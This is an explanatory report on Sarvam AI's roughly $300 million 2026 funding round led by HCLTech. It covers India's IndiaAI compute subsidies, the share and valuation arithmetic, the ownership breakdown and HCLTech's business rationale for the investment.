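# Sarvam AI's $300 million funding round led by HCLTech (June 2026)

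## Sarvam, HCLTech and India's programme for domestic AI

Sarvam is an Indian company that builds artificial intelligence models, with an emphasis on Indian languages, and sells products that run on them. On 15 June 2026 it announced that it had raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, including $150 million from HCLTech, one of India's largest information technology companies. This was the round's first close, the point at which a first group of investors commits while the round stays open to others. Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026) has $300 million at the top, which was the company's target for the round. An extension in August, led by the American chipmaker Nvidia, brought the total to about $309 million.

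### The company and its founders

Sarvam's legal name is Axonwise Private Limited. The company was formed on 14 July 2023 and has its headquarters in Bengaluru, according to HCLTech's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026), a notice to the Indian stock exchanges. HCLTech says in the notice that Sarvam trains and serves AI models for text, images, audio and video, and that its business also includes software services, smart devices and "wearable AI".

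The two founders came from public-interest technology. Pratyush Kumar, the chief executive, teaches as an adjunct at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and earlier co-founded AI4Bharat, an open-source project to build AI for Indian languages. Vivek Raghavan was chief product manager and biometric architect of Aadhaar, the digital identity system that covers more than a billion Indians. Both men told Business Today, in *The Sarvam Moment*, that they wanted to make AI available on the scale of Aadhaar and of UPI, the country's public payments system. According to The Next Web's *Sarvam becomes India’s newest AI unicorn with a $234m round*, Raghavan also worked on AI4Bharat, and Nandan Nilekani backed the project. Nilekani was the first head of the Aadhaar authority and co-founded Infosys, an HCLTech competitor.

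Sarvam had raised fairly little before 2026, but sources differ on the amount. AI Tech Connect puts its seed and Series A rounds at about $41 million together. Business Today, which interviewed the founders, gives $54 million and names Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners among the investors. The difference may be money raised after the Series A, but the magazine gives no breakdown. On either figure, the first close alone brought in more than four times Sarvam's previous total. The team was also small, with some 30 to 40 people working on the models in early 2026, including a core of about 15 on the language models.

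### Models, tokens and chips

Sarvam's main technical products are foundation models. These are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can use to build many different products, such as a telephone agent that reminds people to renew their insurance or a program that reads handwritten land records. A foundation model consists mostly of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. Sarvam's largest model has 105 billion parameters, abbreviated as 105B.

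Training sets those numbers, which start out close to random. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. The training software then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After a very large number of these steps, the model can continue text that was not in its training data, and further training adapts it to answer questions or follow instructions. Developers measure training data in tokens and usually charge customers by the token.

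Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, without changing its parameters. A company pays for training before the model has earned anything, while its inference costs grow with every customer.

Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw images, are good at this because they do many calculations at once. Compute is the general word for this capacity, and a common unit is the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Sarvam trained its 2026 models on Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

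A model's parameters are also called weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published them. Anyone with suitable machines can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Customers of a closed model send requests to someone else's servers and need continuing permission to do so. Indian officials tend to call published models "open source". Strictly, an open-source release must include more than the weights, such as the code and enough information about the data for others to build on the work.

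### HCLTech

HCLTech is an IT services company that builds and runs computer systems for banks, insurers, governments and other organisations. A bank, for example, can hire a few hundred engineers from HCLTech to replace its payments software, move its records to a cloud provider or keep an old mainframe running, instead of employing them itself. Contracts often last years, and the supplier comes to know the client's systems very well. HCLTech also sells its own software. Most of its revenue comes from the United States and Europe.

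HCLTech (2026) reported revenue of $14.7 billion for the year to March 2026, and its investment in Sarvam was about 1 percent of that. The company ranks third by revenue among Indian IT services companies, behind Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys and ahead of Wipro. Deccan Chronicle puts India's IT industry at $300 billion, with around six million workers.

It is also growing slowly, at least at HCLTech, where revenue rose 3.9 percent that year, excluding exchange-rate movements. AAP's *HCLTech FY26 revenue up 3.9%, led by increasing demand for Advanced AI* reports the company's forecast of between 1 and 4 percent growth for the next year. Operating profit was 17.2 percent of revenue, so HCLTech could easily afford the investment, and its slow growth gave it some reason to look for new things to sell.

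### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian state had backed Sarvam more than a year before HCLTech did, through the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). A crore is ten million, and Rs 1 crore was worth about $105,000 at the exchange rate implied by HCLTech's investment, so the budget was about $1.1 billion. The government set aside the largest share, 44 percent, for GPUs and 19 percent, or Rs 1,971.37 crore, for an innovation centre to develop and deploy Indian models, according to Agrawal (2024) in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*. The rest goes to areas such as datasets, applications and training people.

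On 30 January 2025 the mission invited start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs to propose foundation models trained on Indian data. Assessors were to consider the team's record, technical approach, data plan, timetable, proposed uses, legal and ethical compliance, and whether the budget and eventual business made sense (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). Applications came in on a rolling basis, and assessors took them in order of arrival. Shortlisted applicants then presented their plans in detail. IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, planned to give successful applicants grants or compute credits as they reached agreed milestones, and to move to equity funding later.

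The agency had 506 proposals by the end of April 2025. By February 2026 it had chosen 12 developers, a mix of start-ups, larger companies and a university consortium. By August the government was backing 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The developers keep the intellectual property, so HCLTech was investing in a company that owned models the state had helped pay to train.

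"Subsidised compute" under the mission involves two discounts. Private cloud companies own most of the chips, and the ministry asked them to bid for a place in the scheme. Nineteen applied and ten passed the technical review. The lowest bid for each type of chip set its price, and other companies could offer that chip only if they matched it. The mission then pays up to 40 percent of the remaining bill under the rules of January 2025.

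The ministry listed a market price of Rs 400.50 an hour for a six-month reservation of an H100 of the type used in large training clusters. The lowest bid was Rs 139, and with the full subsidy a developer would pay about Rs 83. The discount from the market price to the lowest bid may be overstated, because some of the ministry's market prices are odd. For on-demand use, it listed one such chip at Rs 480 an hour and a set of eight at Rs 11,208, nearly three times as much per chip. Still, the bids were low, and by February 2026 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, was advertising more than 38,000 GPUs at Rs 65 an hour.

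### What Sarvam received

The government selected Sarvam on 26 April 2025, as recorded in the Ministry of Electronics & IT's release *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Press reports disagree about the date, possibly because the release itself is dated 30 May and announces three more developers, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI; IndiaAI counts all four as one first phase of approvals. Sarvam was the first chosen, from a pool of 67 applicants according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. It was assigned to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for government and public services, but in February 2026 it unveiled two models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 105 billion.

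Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) values the government's "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at Rs 246.72 crore, or about $26 million. Press reports put the hardware at 4,096 H100s, which Indian Startup News says Sarvam was to have for six months from the data-centre company Yotta. That many chips running continuously for six months would provide about 18 million GPU-hours, so Rs 246.72 crore works out to roughly Rs 138 per GPU-hour, just under the lowest bid of Rs 139. The official figure therefore appears to be the cost of renting the chips at the mission's price, with little or no cash on top.

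The state's share of that bill is less certain. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore against a project cost of Rs 246.71 crore, which is the standard 40 percent. Its headline, though, announces full subsidies for companies that build foundation models, with 40 percent for other kinds of work. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) gives a third figure, "up to 25%" of compute costs, through a mix of grants and equity. Most likely, Sarvam's award began at 40 percent and the government later raised it to the whole cost, since the government's own 2026 figure for the support matches the whole cost to within a rounding error. But no official document among these sources states this explicitly.

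Even the lower figure, about $10 million, was substantial for a company that had raised $41 million or $54 million privately by then, and the higher one would equal about half of that total. The chips were also scarce. Sarvam's share equalled more than a fifth of the 18,417 GPUs the mission had before the expansion of May 2025. Business Today reports a larger sum, Rs 989 crore, for BharatGen, a consortium of universities led by IIT Bombay. That is about four times the value of Sarvam's support.

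In return for the support, Sarvam gave the government debentures that must convert into shares, so the state stood to become a small shareholder in the same round as HCLTech, according to The Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*.

### Sovereign AI

Officials, Sarvam and HCLTech all describe the aim of this spending as sovereign AI. Sovereign AI is AI that a country or company can run, change and keep running without a foreign party's permission. Such permission had become a more practical concern three days before Sarvam's announcement, when a US order forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models from users outside the United States.

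Definitions of sovereign AI differ on how much a country has to control. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) first defines it as a nation designing, developing and governing AI with its own infrastructure, data and talent. Hardly any country could meet that definition, and the paper goes on to treat sovereignty as a spectrum, on which a country may be strong in models and weak in semiconductors. Sarvam's own definition, in the press release attached to HCLTech's filing, concerns who keeps the benefits, and under it the "value loops of data, models, and agents" should stay within a country or company. Including companies widens the market considerably, because a German insurer, for example, could buy sovereign AI from Sarvam if the insurer controlled the system itself.

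Sarvam does well on the narrower tests. It trained its 2026 models in India, and anyone who holds the published weights can keep running them whatever happens to Sarvam or to India's relations with the United States. But American firms supplied all 38,000 GPUs that the IndiaAI Mission had in early 2026, as Joshi notes, and Raghavan told Business Today that India would have to keep importing its chips, though that could change in perhaps five years.

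## The terms of the round and who bought what

Sarvam sold shares in this round in June and August 2026, both times at about Rs 344,570 (about $3,600) each. The round was a Series B, which follows a start-up's seed and Series A rounds. HCLTech was by far the largest buyer, paying $150 million for 10.46 percent of the company. Nvidia bought about a sixth as much in August.

### Reports before the deal

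Press reports of the deal appeared from March onwards, and the sums and investors they named kept changing. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI To Raise $250Mn from Nvidia, Accel & HCLTech* (2026) cites the news site Moneycontrol for talks about raising $200 million to $250 million from investors including Nvidia, HCLTech and the venture capital firm Accel. Outlook Business' *India’s Sarvam AI Eyes $350 Mn Round Backed by Nvidia, Amazon* cites an Economic Times report that Sarvam would raise up to $350 million, with Nvidia, Amazon and HCLTech together providing $150 million to $200 million. The parties had reportedly already signed term sheets, which set out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contracts and are usually mostly non-binding. Amazon and Accel are missing from the later lists of investors, so either their talks failed or the reports were wrong about them.

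By 14 May Moneycontrol had reported most of the final deal. Kumar (2026), in *HCLTech Plans To Invest $150 Million In Sarvam AI*, relays its figures of $300 million raised at a valuation of $1.5 billion, with $150 million from HCLTech and $50 million from Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm. The other $100 million was to come from Nvidia, Prosperity7 (a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco), Activate, Glade Brook and others. Moneycontrol's sources also expected three existing shareholders to take part: Khosla Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Peak XV Partners. Outlook Business attributes the story to people familiar with the talks, who had HCLTech's sum right a month in advance. Of the investors named, only Lightspeed and Prosperity7 are missing from accounts of the finished round, apart from one disputed mention of Lightspeed.

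### The first close

On 15 June Sarvam AI named four investors in the first $234 million: HCLTech, Bessemer, Khosla Ventures and Peak XV. HCLTech invested $150 million, or 64 percent, which leaves $84 million for the other three. None of those three published its amount, but if Bessemer invested the $50 million that Moneycontrol expected, Khosla and Peak XV together invested about $34 million.

Sarvam called HCLTech the "lead strategic investor". A strategic investor invests for business advantage as well as financial return, whereas a venture capital firm like Bessemer mainly wants to sell its shares later at a profit. Business Recorder describes Bessemer as a co-leader of the round, which is consistent with Sarvam's description because a round can have one lead investor of each kind.

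Lightspeed did not take part in the round. Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026) lists it among the June investors, but this is probably a mistake. Business Today reported that Lightspeed did not participate, and Sarvam's announcement mentions only Khosla and Peak XV as returning investors. SCC Online's *CAM advises Bessemer Venture Partners*, a notice about the work of Bessemer's own lawyers, who would have known, names the same two. An early investor that skips a round keeps its shares but owns a smaller fraction of a company with more cash. Skipping a round can be a sign of doubt about the price, but it can also mean that the fund has little money left or already holds as much as it wants. None of the reports gives Lightspeed's reason.

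Sarvam gave no date for the remaining $66 million. Some coverage did not distinguish the target from the money committed. For example, four days after the announcement, Bar & Bench's *Trilegal, TT&A, Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas act on Sarvam AI* (2026) described the company as raising the full $300 million.

### What HCLTech told the stock exchanges

HCLTech is publicly traded, so it had to notify the stock exchanges, and its filing is the most exact document about the deal. HCLTech reported that it would acquire 41,421 equity shares, or 10.46 percent of Sarvam, for Rs 1,427.25 crore. The payment was entirely in cash, whereas technology companies sometimes pay for investments partly in services or in their own shares.

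The purchase needed no governmental or regulatory approval, and HCLTech expected to complete it within two weeks of signing. HCLTech also said that neither its controlling shareholders nor their other companies had any interest in Sarvam.

Sarvam itself received the money. The filing describes the investment as funding for Sarvam's research and access to compute, which implies that HCLTech bought new shares from Sarvam. If it had bought existing shares from an early investor, the money would have gone to that investor.

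Neither company seems to have announced the completion separately. But on 13 July HCLTech's chief executive, C Vijayakumar, told analysts about "a recent strategic investment of $150 million" (*HCL Technologies Limited Q1 FY'27 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026), and reports in August treat HCLTech as a shareholder.

### Why $150 million bought 10.46 percent

Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation was post-money, meaning the price per share multiplied by all the shares, including those issued in the round. At that valuation, $150 million should buy exactly 10 percent, but HCLTech reported a 10.46 percent stake.

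The filing contains enough to explain the difference. Rs 1,427.25 crore divided by 41,421 shares is Rs 344,572 a share, which matches the August price of Rs 344,570, allowing for rounding in the total. If 41,421 shares were 10.46 percent of the company, Sarvam had about 396,000 shares after the first close. At Rs 344,570 a share, the company was then worth about Rs 13,645 crore, or $1.43 billion at about Rs 95 to the dollar.

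The rest of the difference comes from the $66 million Sarvam had not yet raised. Sarvam's $1.5 billion figure included the full $300 million, as if every investor had already committed, while HCLTech calculated its percentage from the shares that existed after the first close. HCLTech's stake would fall to about 10 percent once Sarvam sold the remaining shares at the same price.

The round valued Sarvam, which had little revenue, at about $1.2 billion before the new money was added. This pre-money valuation is about the same whether one subtracts $300 million from $1.5 billion or $234 million from $1.43 billion. It is a better measure of what the investors thought Sarvam's existing business and prospects were worth, because it excludes the cash they had just paid in.

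The distinction also affects the claim in several reports that Sarvam's valuation had risen about sevenfold since its previous round, which Kumar dates to 2023. One seventh of $1.5 billion is about $214 million. If that was a post-money figure, as is usual, the fair comparison is with the new round's pre-money valuation of $1.2 billion, because the new investors' cash did not raise the value of the older shares. On this basis, the early shareholders' holdings rose to about 5.6 times their earlier value.

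If all the June investors paid the same price per share as HCLTech, their $234 million would have bought about 64,600 shares.

| | New shares | Total shares afterwards | Value of the company | HCLTech's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | | about 331,400 | $1.20 billion | none |
| First close, June | about 64,600 | about 396,000 | $1.43 billion | 10.46% |
| Extension, August | 20,251 | about 416,200 | $1.51 billion | 9.95% |

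### The August extension

News of the rest of the round came in early August, when Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, confirmed to the Economic Times that Nvidia had invested. *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites a filing with the Registrar of Companies, the public office where Indian companies record share issues. According to the filing, Sarvam was to issue 20,244 Series B preference shares and seven equity shares at Rs 344,570 each.

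Together these 20,251 shares cost Rs 697.8 crore, or about $73 million at the June exchange rate. Kanchwala gives $75 million, and Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA* gives $74 million. The whole round therefore raised between $307 million and $309 million, slightly more than its target. Kanchwala puts the company's total funding to date at nearly $349 million. Subtracting the Series B leaves about $40 million for Sarvam's earlier rounds, close to the lower of the two figures reported for them.

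Nvidia paid roughly Rs 238 crore, about $25 million, for 1.66 percent of Sarvam. At the issue price, this comes to about 6,900 shares, or a third of the extension. Nvidia led the extension, but HCLTech had bought six times as many shares in June. Pratyush Kumar said that Sarvam was the first Indian company to receive an investment from Nvidia.

Glade Brook Capital, an American investment firm, paid close to Rs 190 crore for 1.33 percent. The remaining amount, about Rs 270 crore, is more than Nvidia's contribution and came from smaller investors whose individual amounts the reports do not give. They include the private equity firm Gaja Capital, Sanjay Kalra, Jyotika Kapoor, several angel investors, who invest their own money, and family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families.

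The list also includes IndiGo Ventures, the venture capital arm of the airline IndiGo. Webindia123's *IndiGo Ventures backs sovereign AI firm Sarvam in Series B funding round* (2026) confirmed the investment on 29 August but did not give an amount. IndiGo had already worked with Sarvam on AI for passengers and airline staff. The round therefore had at least three corporate investors with business ties to Sarvam: HCLTech as a partner that would sell Sarvam's technology, Nvidia as a supplier and IndiGo as a user.

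Activate's role in the round is less clear. According to Entrepreneur India, its founder, Aakrit Vaish, wrote on LinkedIn that the investment was Activate's largest ever in one company and that it had brought in family offices and some of the fund's own backers. But neither Kanchwala nor Venture Intelligence lists Activate as an investor. Some of the trusts and individuals they do list may be the backers Vaish meant, investing alongside the fund or under its arrangement. That would explain the discrepancy, although no report makes the connection.

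Nvidia paid the same price in August that investors had paid in June, most likely because the August investment completed a round whose terms Sarvam had already agreed. Reports had named Nvidia as a likely participant since March. Sarvam's value rose from $1.43 billion to $1.51 billion only because the company now held more cash.

HCLTech bought no further shares in August, so its 41,421 shares fell to 9.95 percent of a total of about 416,200. They were still worth Rs 1,427 crore at the issue price. This fall in percentage, known as dilution, did not reduce the value of HCLTech's stake because the new investors paid the same price, but it would have if Sarvam had sold the new shares for less.

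### Ordinary and preference shares

HCLTech and the August investors paid the same price, but apparently for different kinds of share. HCLTech's filing lists all 41,421 shares as equity shares, the Indian legal term for ordinary shares. In August, all but seven of the new shares were preference shares.

The difference between ordinary and preference shares matters most if the company does badly. Ordinary shareholders get a proportional part of whatever is left after everyone with a prior claim, including preference shareholders, has been paid. In venture capital deals, when someone buys the company, preference shareholders can usually either get back what they invested or convert their shares into ordinary ones and take a proportional part of the price, whichever is worth more.

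If a buyer paid $500 million for Sarvam, a third of its valuation in this round, Nvidia's proportional share would be about $8 million. With a standard preference, it would take back its $25 million instead, and the August investors as a group would take back about $73 million. HCLTech would then share the remaining $427 million with the other shareholders and receive about $45 million for its $150 million investment. It would get even less if Bessemer and the earlier investors also had preferences, as they probably do. But if Sarvam sold for $5 billion, all the preference shareholders would convert, and the two kinds of share would pay the same.

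This example assumes the most common terms, as Sarvam has not published the actual ones. Indian start-ups normally issue preference shares that must eventually convert into ordinary shares. For example, the AI company Neysa raised $30 million by issuing 111,532 compulsorily convertible preference shares and 12,592 equity shares, according to Entrackr's *Decoding Neysa’s Series A round, valuation and shareholding pattern*. Sarvam's Series B shares are probably of this type. The figures match the stakes reported for Nvidia and HCLTech only if each preference share counts as one ordinary share.

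The seven equity shares, worth about $25,000 in all, may have been included with the 20,244 preference shares to make a new investor a voting member from the start, which takes only one equity share. Under Indian company law, preference shareholders normally vote only on matters that directly affect their rights, though a private company may give them broader voting rights.

On the public record, HCLTech paid the full price for ordinary shares, which carry less protection. A private contract may give it many of the same protections anyway. "Equity shares" in the stock exchange form could conceivably mean shares in general, but this seems unlikely, because the term has a definite legal meaning and HCLTech used it beside an exact number of shares in a document signed by its company secretary. HCLTech may also have cared less than a venture fund would about recovering its money if Sarvam were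 sold at a low price, since it wanted access to Sarvam's technology as well as a return.

### Who owns Sarvam after the round

The two founders together own 38.44 percent, according to Venture Intelligence. This is less than half, so Kanchwala is wrong to call it a "combined majority interest". The founders are the largest identified group of shareholders, but they would need support from others to win an ordinary vote.

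The founders may not have had a majority before the round either. Their 38.44 percent of 416,200 shares is about 160,000 shares. If they held the same number before the round, they had roughly 48 percent of the 331,400 shares that existed then. They seem to retain a veto over the largest decisions. An Indian company needs three-quarters of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, which is required for steps such as changing its articles of association. If votes follow shareholdings, the founders can block one together, while HCLTech cannot block one alone at normal attendance.

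Investors in the round bought about a fifth of the company. A larger share belongs to holders about whom little is publicly known.

| Holder | Stake after August | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 38.44% | reported |
| HCLTech | 9.95% | reported |
| Bessemer, Khosla and Peak XV, shares bought in June | about 5.6% | calculated from $84 million |
| Nvidia | 1.66% | reported |
| Glade Brook | 1.33% | reported |
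| Other August investors | about 1.9% | calculated from the remaining shares |
| Everyone else | about 41% | remainder |

"Everyone else" is mainly the early investors' older shares, including those of Lightspeed, Khosla and Peak XV. It may also include shares set aside for employees, depending on how Sarvam and HCLTech counted. Bessemer alone would have about 3.3 percent if it did invest $50 million.

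The Indian government may also belong in this table, because it received convertible debentures (a form of loan) in return for its computing support. On 25 June The Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times, reported that these would probably convert into a 1 to 2 percent stake in Sarvam during the current round. An official had told the newspaper that the mission's support had to result in some form of "value capture".

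The size of that stake is a clue to how much of Sarvam's computing bill the state paid, which official and press accounts disagree on. At this round's price, the Rs 246.72 crore given by the Press Information Bureau would buy about 7,200 shares, or 1.7 percent, well inside the reported range. The Rs 98.68 crore subsidy given in press reports would buy only 0.7 percent. To get even 1 percent for that amount, the government would have needed a discount of about a third on the price HCLTech paid. Investors who come in early through convertible debt often get a discount, so the size of the stake is only moderate evidence for the larger figure.

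It is also unclear whether the debentures have converted. New shares worth 1 to 2 percent would have reduced HCLTech's stake to about 9.8 percent by August, but the reported figure was 9.95 percent. Either the government had not yet received its shares, or Sarvam had already been counting them since June.

### Terms that nobody has published

An investor of HCLTech's size would ordinarily negotiate for rights as well as shares. These might include a board seat or a non-voting observer, regular financial information, a veto over some decisions, and a right to buy into future rounds or to match any offer for the whole company. Neither HCLTech nor Sarvam has disclosed whether the deal includes any of these, and the reports based on the August registry filing do not mention them.

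HCLTech's filing doesn't mention board seats or special rights, but this is weak evidence that it has none, because none of the form's ten entries covers them. One entry is for the percentage of "shareholding / control acquired", where HCLTech gave only its shares and percentage. Elsewhere in the form it calls the deal a minority investment. HCLTech evidently did not consider itself to be taking control, though it could still have a board seat.

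The lack of a regulatory approval doesn't settle the question either. Bar & Bench lists competition lawyers on the teams advising both HCLTech and Bessemer, so the buyers did look into whether they needed approval. But India's merger rules generally exempt investments in companies with revenue as small as Sarvam's unless the deal is very large, whether or not the buyer gets a board seat.

Exclusivity would matter more to other companies, since HCLTech's rivals, such as Infosys, might also want to sell systems based on Sarvam's models. HCLTech could hardly keep them from using the models Sarvam has already published, but it could in principle have obtained first use of later ones, or a promise from Sarvam not to build custom models with a competitor. Neither company has announced such terms. No other large Indian IT services company is among the named investors, but perhaps none wanted to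 invest.

HCLTech is evidently free to sell its clients other companies' AI, though it is less clear what Sarvam has promised HCLTech. When an analyst asked on the July call whether HCLTech could take Sarvam's low-cost models to clients abroad, Vijayakumar said he thought there was an opportunity and called Sarvam "a very good option", but added that the model "need not be Sarvam because there are other options as well". On the same call he described expanded work with Google Cloud on its Gemini models.

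## Why HCLTech put in $150 million

HCLTech invested in Sarvam mainly to win new work building and running AI systems, because AI is making much of its existing work cheaper. This strategy makes sense, but it is a better reason to partner with Sarvam than to buy a tenth of the company. By early December 2026, the two companies had announced little together beyond a planned data centre.

### How AI lowers the price of IT services

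IT services companies have traditionally priced their work by the hours it takes. A bank that needs 50 engineers to maintain its software pays for their hours, or pays a fixed price based on the hours the supplier expects. If AI tools allow 40 engineers to do the same work, the hourly bill falls by a fifth. A fixed price protects the supplier until the contract comes up for renewal. Then the client will ask for the saving, and a competitor with the same tools will offer it.

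In April, HCLTech's chief executive, C Vijayakumar, told analysts that a contract that used to be worth $100 million might now bring in $80 million, "just on a rough ballpark" (*HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). At that rate, a supplier has to win five contracts to book what four used to bring. HCLTech still kept its new bookings level, at $9.3 billion for the year to March 2026. Vijayakumar said it had also turned down contracts that would have added at least $1 billion, because they made no sense for the company.

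HCLTech is helping to bring prices down. The Chatter's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model* quotes Vijayakumar in 2025 saying that HCLTech shows clients what they would save by letting it use AI Force, its software for doing IT work with AI. He accepted that this meant "some reduction in revenue". HCLTech would probably lose more revenue by holding back, since the client could hire someone else. The large Indian companies are also tying more of their fees to results instead of hours, according to Dugar, a Reuters reporter. A supplier that charges for a working payroll system keeps whatever it saves by using fewer people, at least until the next negotiation.

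On the April call, Vijayakumar divided the industry's work into three parts. AI disrupts about 40 percent of it, such as customer support and traditional software maintenance, and he thought this part could shrink by 3 to 5 percent a year. Another 55 percent, including data, cybersecurity and cloud work, could grow by 10 percent or more. The remaining 5 percent, new AI work such as building AI data centres and designing chips, was growing by 30 percent. He said this last part could exceed 20 percent of the market in five years, but at the growth rates he gave, it would reach only about 13 percent.

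For HCLTech as a whole, Vijayakumar put the loss at 2 to 3 percent of revenue a year, or roughly $290 million to $440 million. This is in addition to the price cuts clients were already getting before AI, and he said very little of it had shown up in the accounts so far. *HCL Technologies* (2026), a report by the brokerage Motilal Oswal, takes his 3 to 5 percent as the annual loss for the whole industry and calculates that 15 to 20 percent of revenue is at risk over four to five years. That reading is probably right, although Vijayakumar first applied the figure only to the disrupted 40 percent. If it applied only there, the industry would lose at most 2 percent a year and HCLTech would be worse off than its competitors, which he is unlikely to have meant.

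HCLTech reports its newer work separately as "advanced AI" revenue. In October, HCLTech (2026) put this at an annualised $876 million, which is four times the latest quarter's $219 million. It earned less than that over the previous twelve months. According to IANS's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore* (2026), the quarterly figure was 78 percent higher than a year earlier.

| Quarter ending | Advanced AI revenue | Annualised | Share of total revenue |
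|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $155 million | $620 million | 4.2% |
| June 2026 | $171 million | $684 million | 4.7% |
| September 2026 | $219 million | $876 million | about 5.9% |

The annualised figure rose by about $380 million over the year to September. That is within the range of HCLTech's estimated loss from cheaper services, so the new work is about large enough to replace the loss. But much of the new work has little to do with Sarvam. It includes contracts to build AI data centres for large technology companies, and HCLTech said on the July call that one of these contracts had just grown by more than $180 million.

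### How Sarvam could bring in revenue

HCLTech named three benefits it expected from the investment in its stock exchange filing: language models for particular industries and clients, wider use of Sarvam's multilingual technology, and sovereign AI for governments and regulated industries. The filing has no revenue targets for them.

The models for industries and clients would mostly be small language models, which cost less to run because they have fewer parameters than the largest models. Engineers fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a narrower set of data, such as an insurer's past claims. HCLTech says this can give clients better performance for their money.

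On the July call, Vijayakumar described the system he expects large companies to adopt. Small models, running on machines the company controls, would handle ordinary work. When a task needs one of the most powerful general models, a gateway would remove sensitive information from the request, keep a record and limit the cost. At an insurer, for example, a small model might sort incoming claims, while the gateway would remove the customer's name from a difficult legal question before sending it to an outside model.

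The insurer would pay HCLTech to clean up the old claims records, train the model, connect it to the claims software and then keep everything running. Vijayakumar said that training small models takes "a lot of data work" for every client, and he compared the opportunity to an earlier boom in engineering services. Training and maintaining a separate model for each client could replace some of the hours of work that AI coding tools eliminate.

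He argued that even if the price of a token falls, clients will use so many more tokens that their total bills will rise, which gives them a reason to move routine work to cheaper models. This seems plausible, but his claim that small models are also more accurate "where it matters" is less certain, because general models keep improving. An insurer that pays to train its own model may find a year later that a general model does the job better without special training.

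In India, the multilingual business might include a state government telephone service that answers farmers' questions about subsidies in their own languages. Sarvam would provide the speech and language models, and HCLTech would connect them to the government's records and run the service. In an interview summarised in *Why Sarvam's unicorn round is a test case* (Sharma and Goel, 2026), Vijayakumar named banking, insurance, government technology and citizen services as targets. HCLTech's revenue grew by 16.9 percent in India in the year to the June quarter, compared with 2.9 percent in the United States and 0.1 percent in Europe.

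HCLTech also hopes to sell these abilities abroad, but its American and European clients have limited use for Marathi or Tamil, so it would probably have to sell Sarvam's methods instead. A team that can train speech models for languages with little written material could do the same for languages in parts of Africa or Southeast Asia, though that would be new work and HCLTech has not described such a project.

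Sovereign AI could bring HCLTech larger contracts. Besides a model, a bank or ministry that will not send its data to a foreign company needs machines to run it on, applications, security and people to maintain it all, and HCLTech wants to sell the whole set. Vijayakumar told analysts in July that companies as well as governments want this, since they don't want their know-how "disappearing into someone else's models".

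Sarvam is hardest to replace for buyers who insist on an Indian model. Other buyers could run an open-weight model from China or the United States on their own machines, and HCLTech could install it for them. The investment therefore looks largely like a bet on India. In its *HCL Technologies Q1FY27 Result Review* (2026), the broker BarodaeTrade similarly interpreted the Sarvam stake, together with HCLTech's data-centre plans, as a move into the Indian market for AI services.

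### Who does what, and the results so far

In *Here's why HCLTech is betting $150 million on Sarvam*, Sarvam's founders told Agarwal (2026) that Sarvam will keep building AI platforms, while HCLTech will build industry-specific applications on top of them and sell these to its clients. This lets each company do what it already does best, since Sarvam has few salespeople to reach overseas clients and HCLTech is not known for training large models from scratch.

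Vijayakumar's account in July suggests that Sarvam's expertise matters to HCLTech at least as much as its finished models. He mentioned Sarvam's help in building the systems for training, its research skills and its ability to train small models on a company's data. He added that HCLTech could use other models, and said the advantage of the closer partnership was "stronger execution". On this view, Sarvam's researchers would help HCLTech's engineers even when the client uses a different model.

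The division is less clear in practice, because Sarvam also sells directly to Indian banks and insurers, the same kinds of client that HCLTech wants to reach. Sarvam has also partnered with IBM, which competes with HCLTech for IT services contracts. IANS's *IBM-Sarvam AI Partnership Strengthens India's Sovereign Tech* (2026) reported at the end of July, six weeks after HCLTech's investment, that IBM would combine its Sovereign Core platform with Sarvam's models for Indian government agencies and regulated companies, with pilot projects at an IBM centre in Lucknow. This work falls under one of the three opportunities in HCLTech's filing.

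The main joint project is a data centre in Bhubaneswar, the capital of the eastern state of Odisha. HCLTech (2026) announced on 24 July that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam and the state government. The planned cost, including financial help from the state, is Rs 14,257 crore (about $1.5 billion), about ten times what HCLTech paid for its Sarvam shares. There, HCLTech would use Sarvam's models to offer applications for particular industries.

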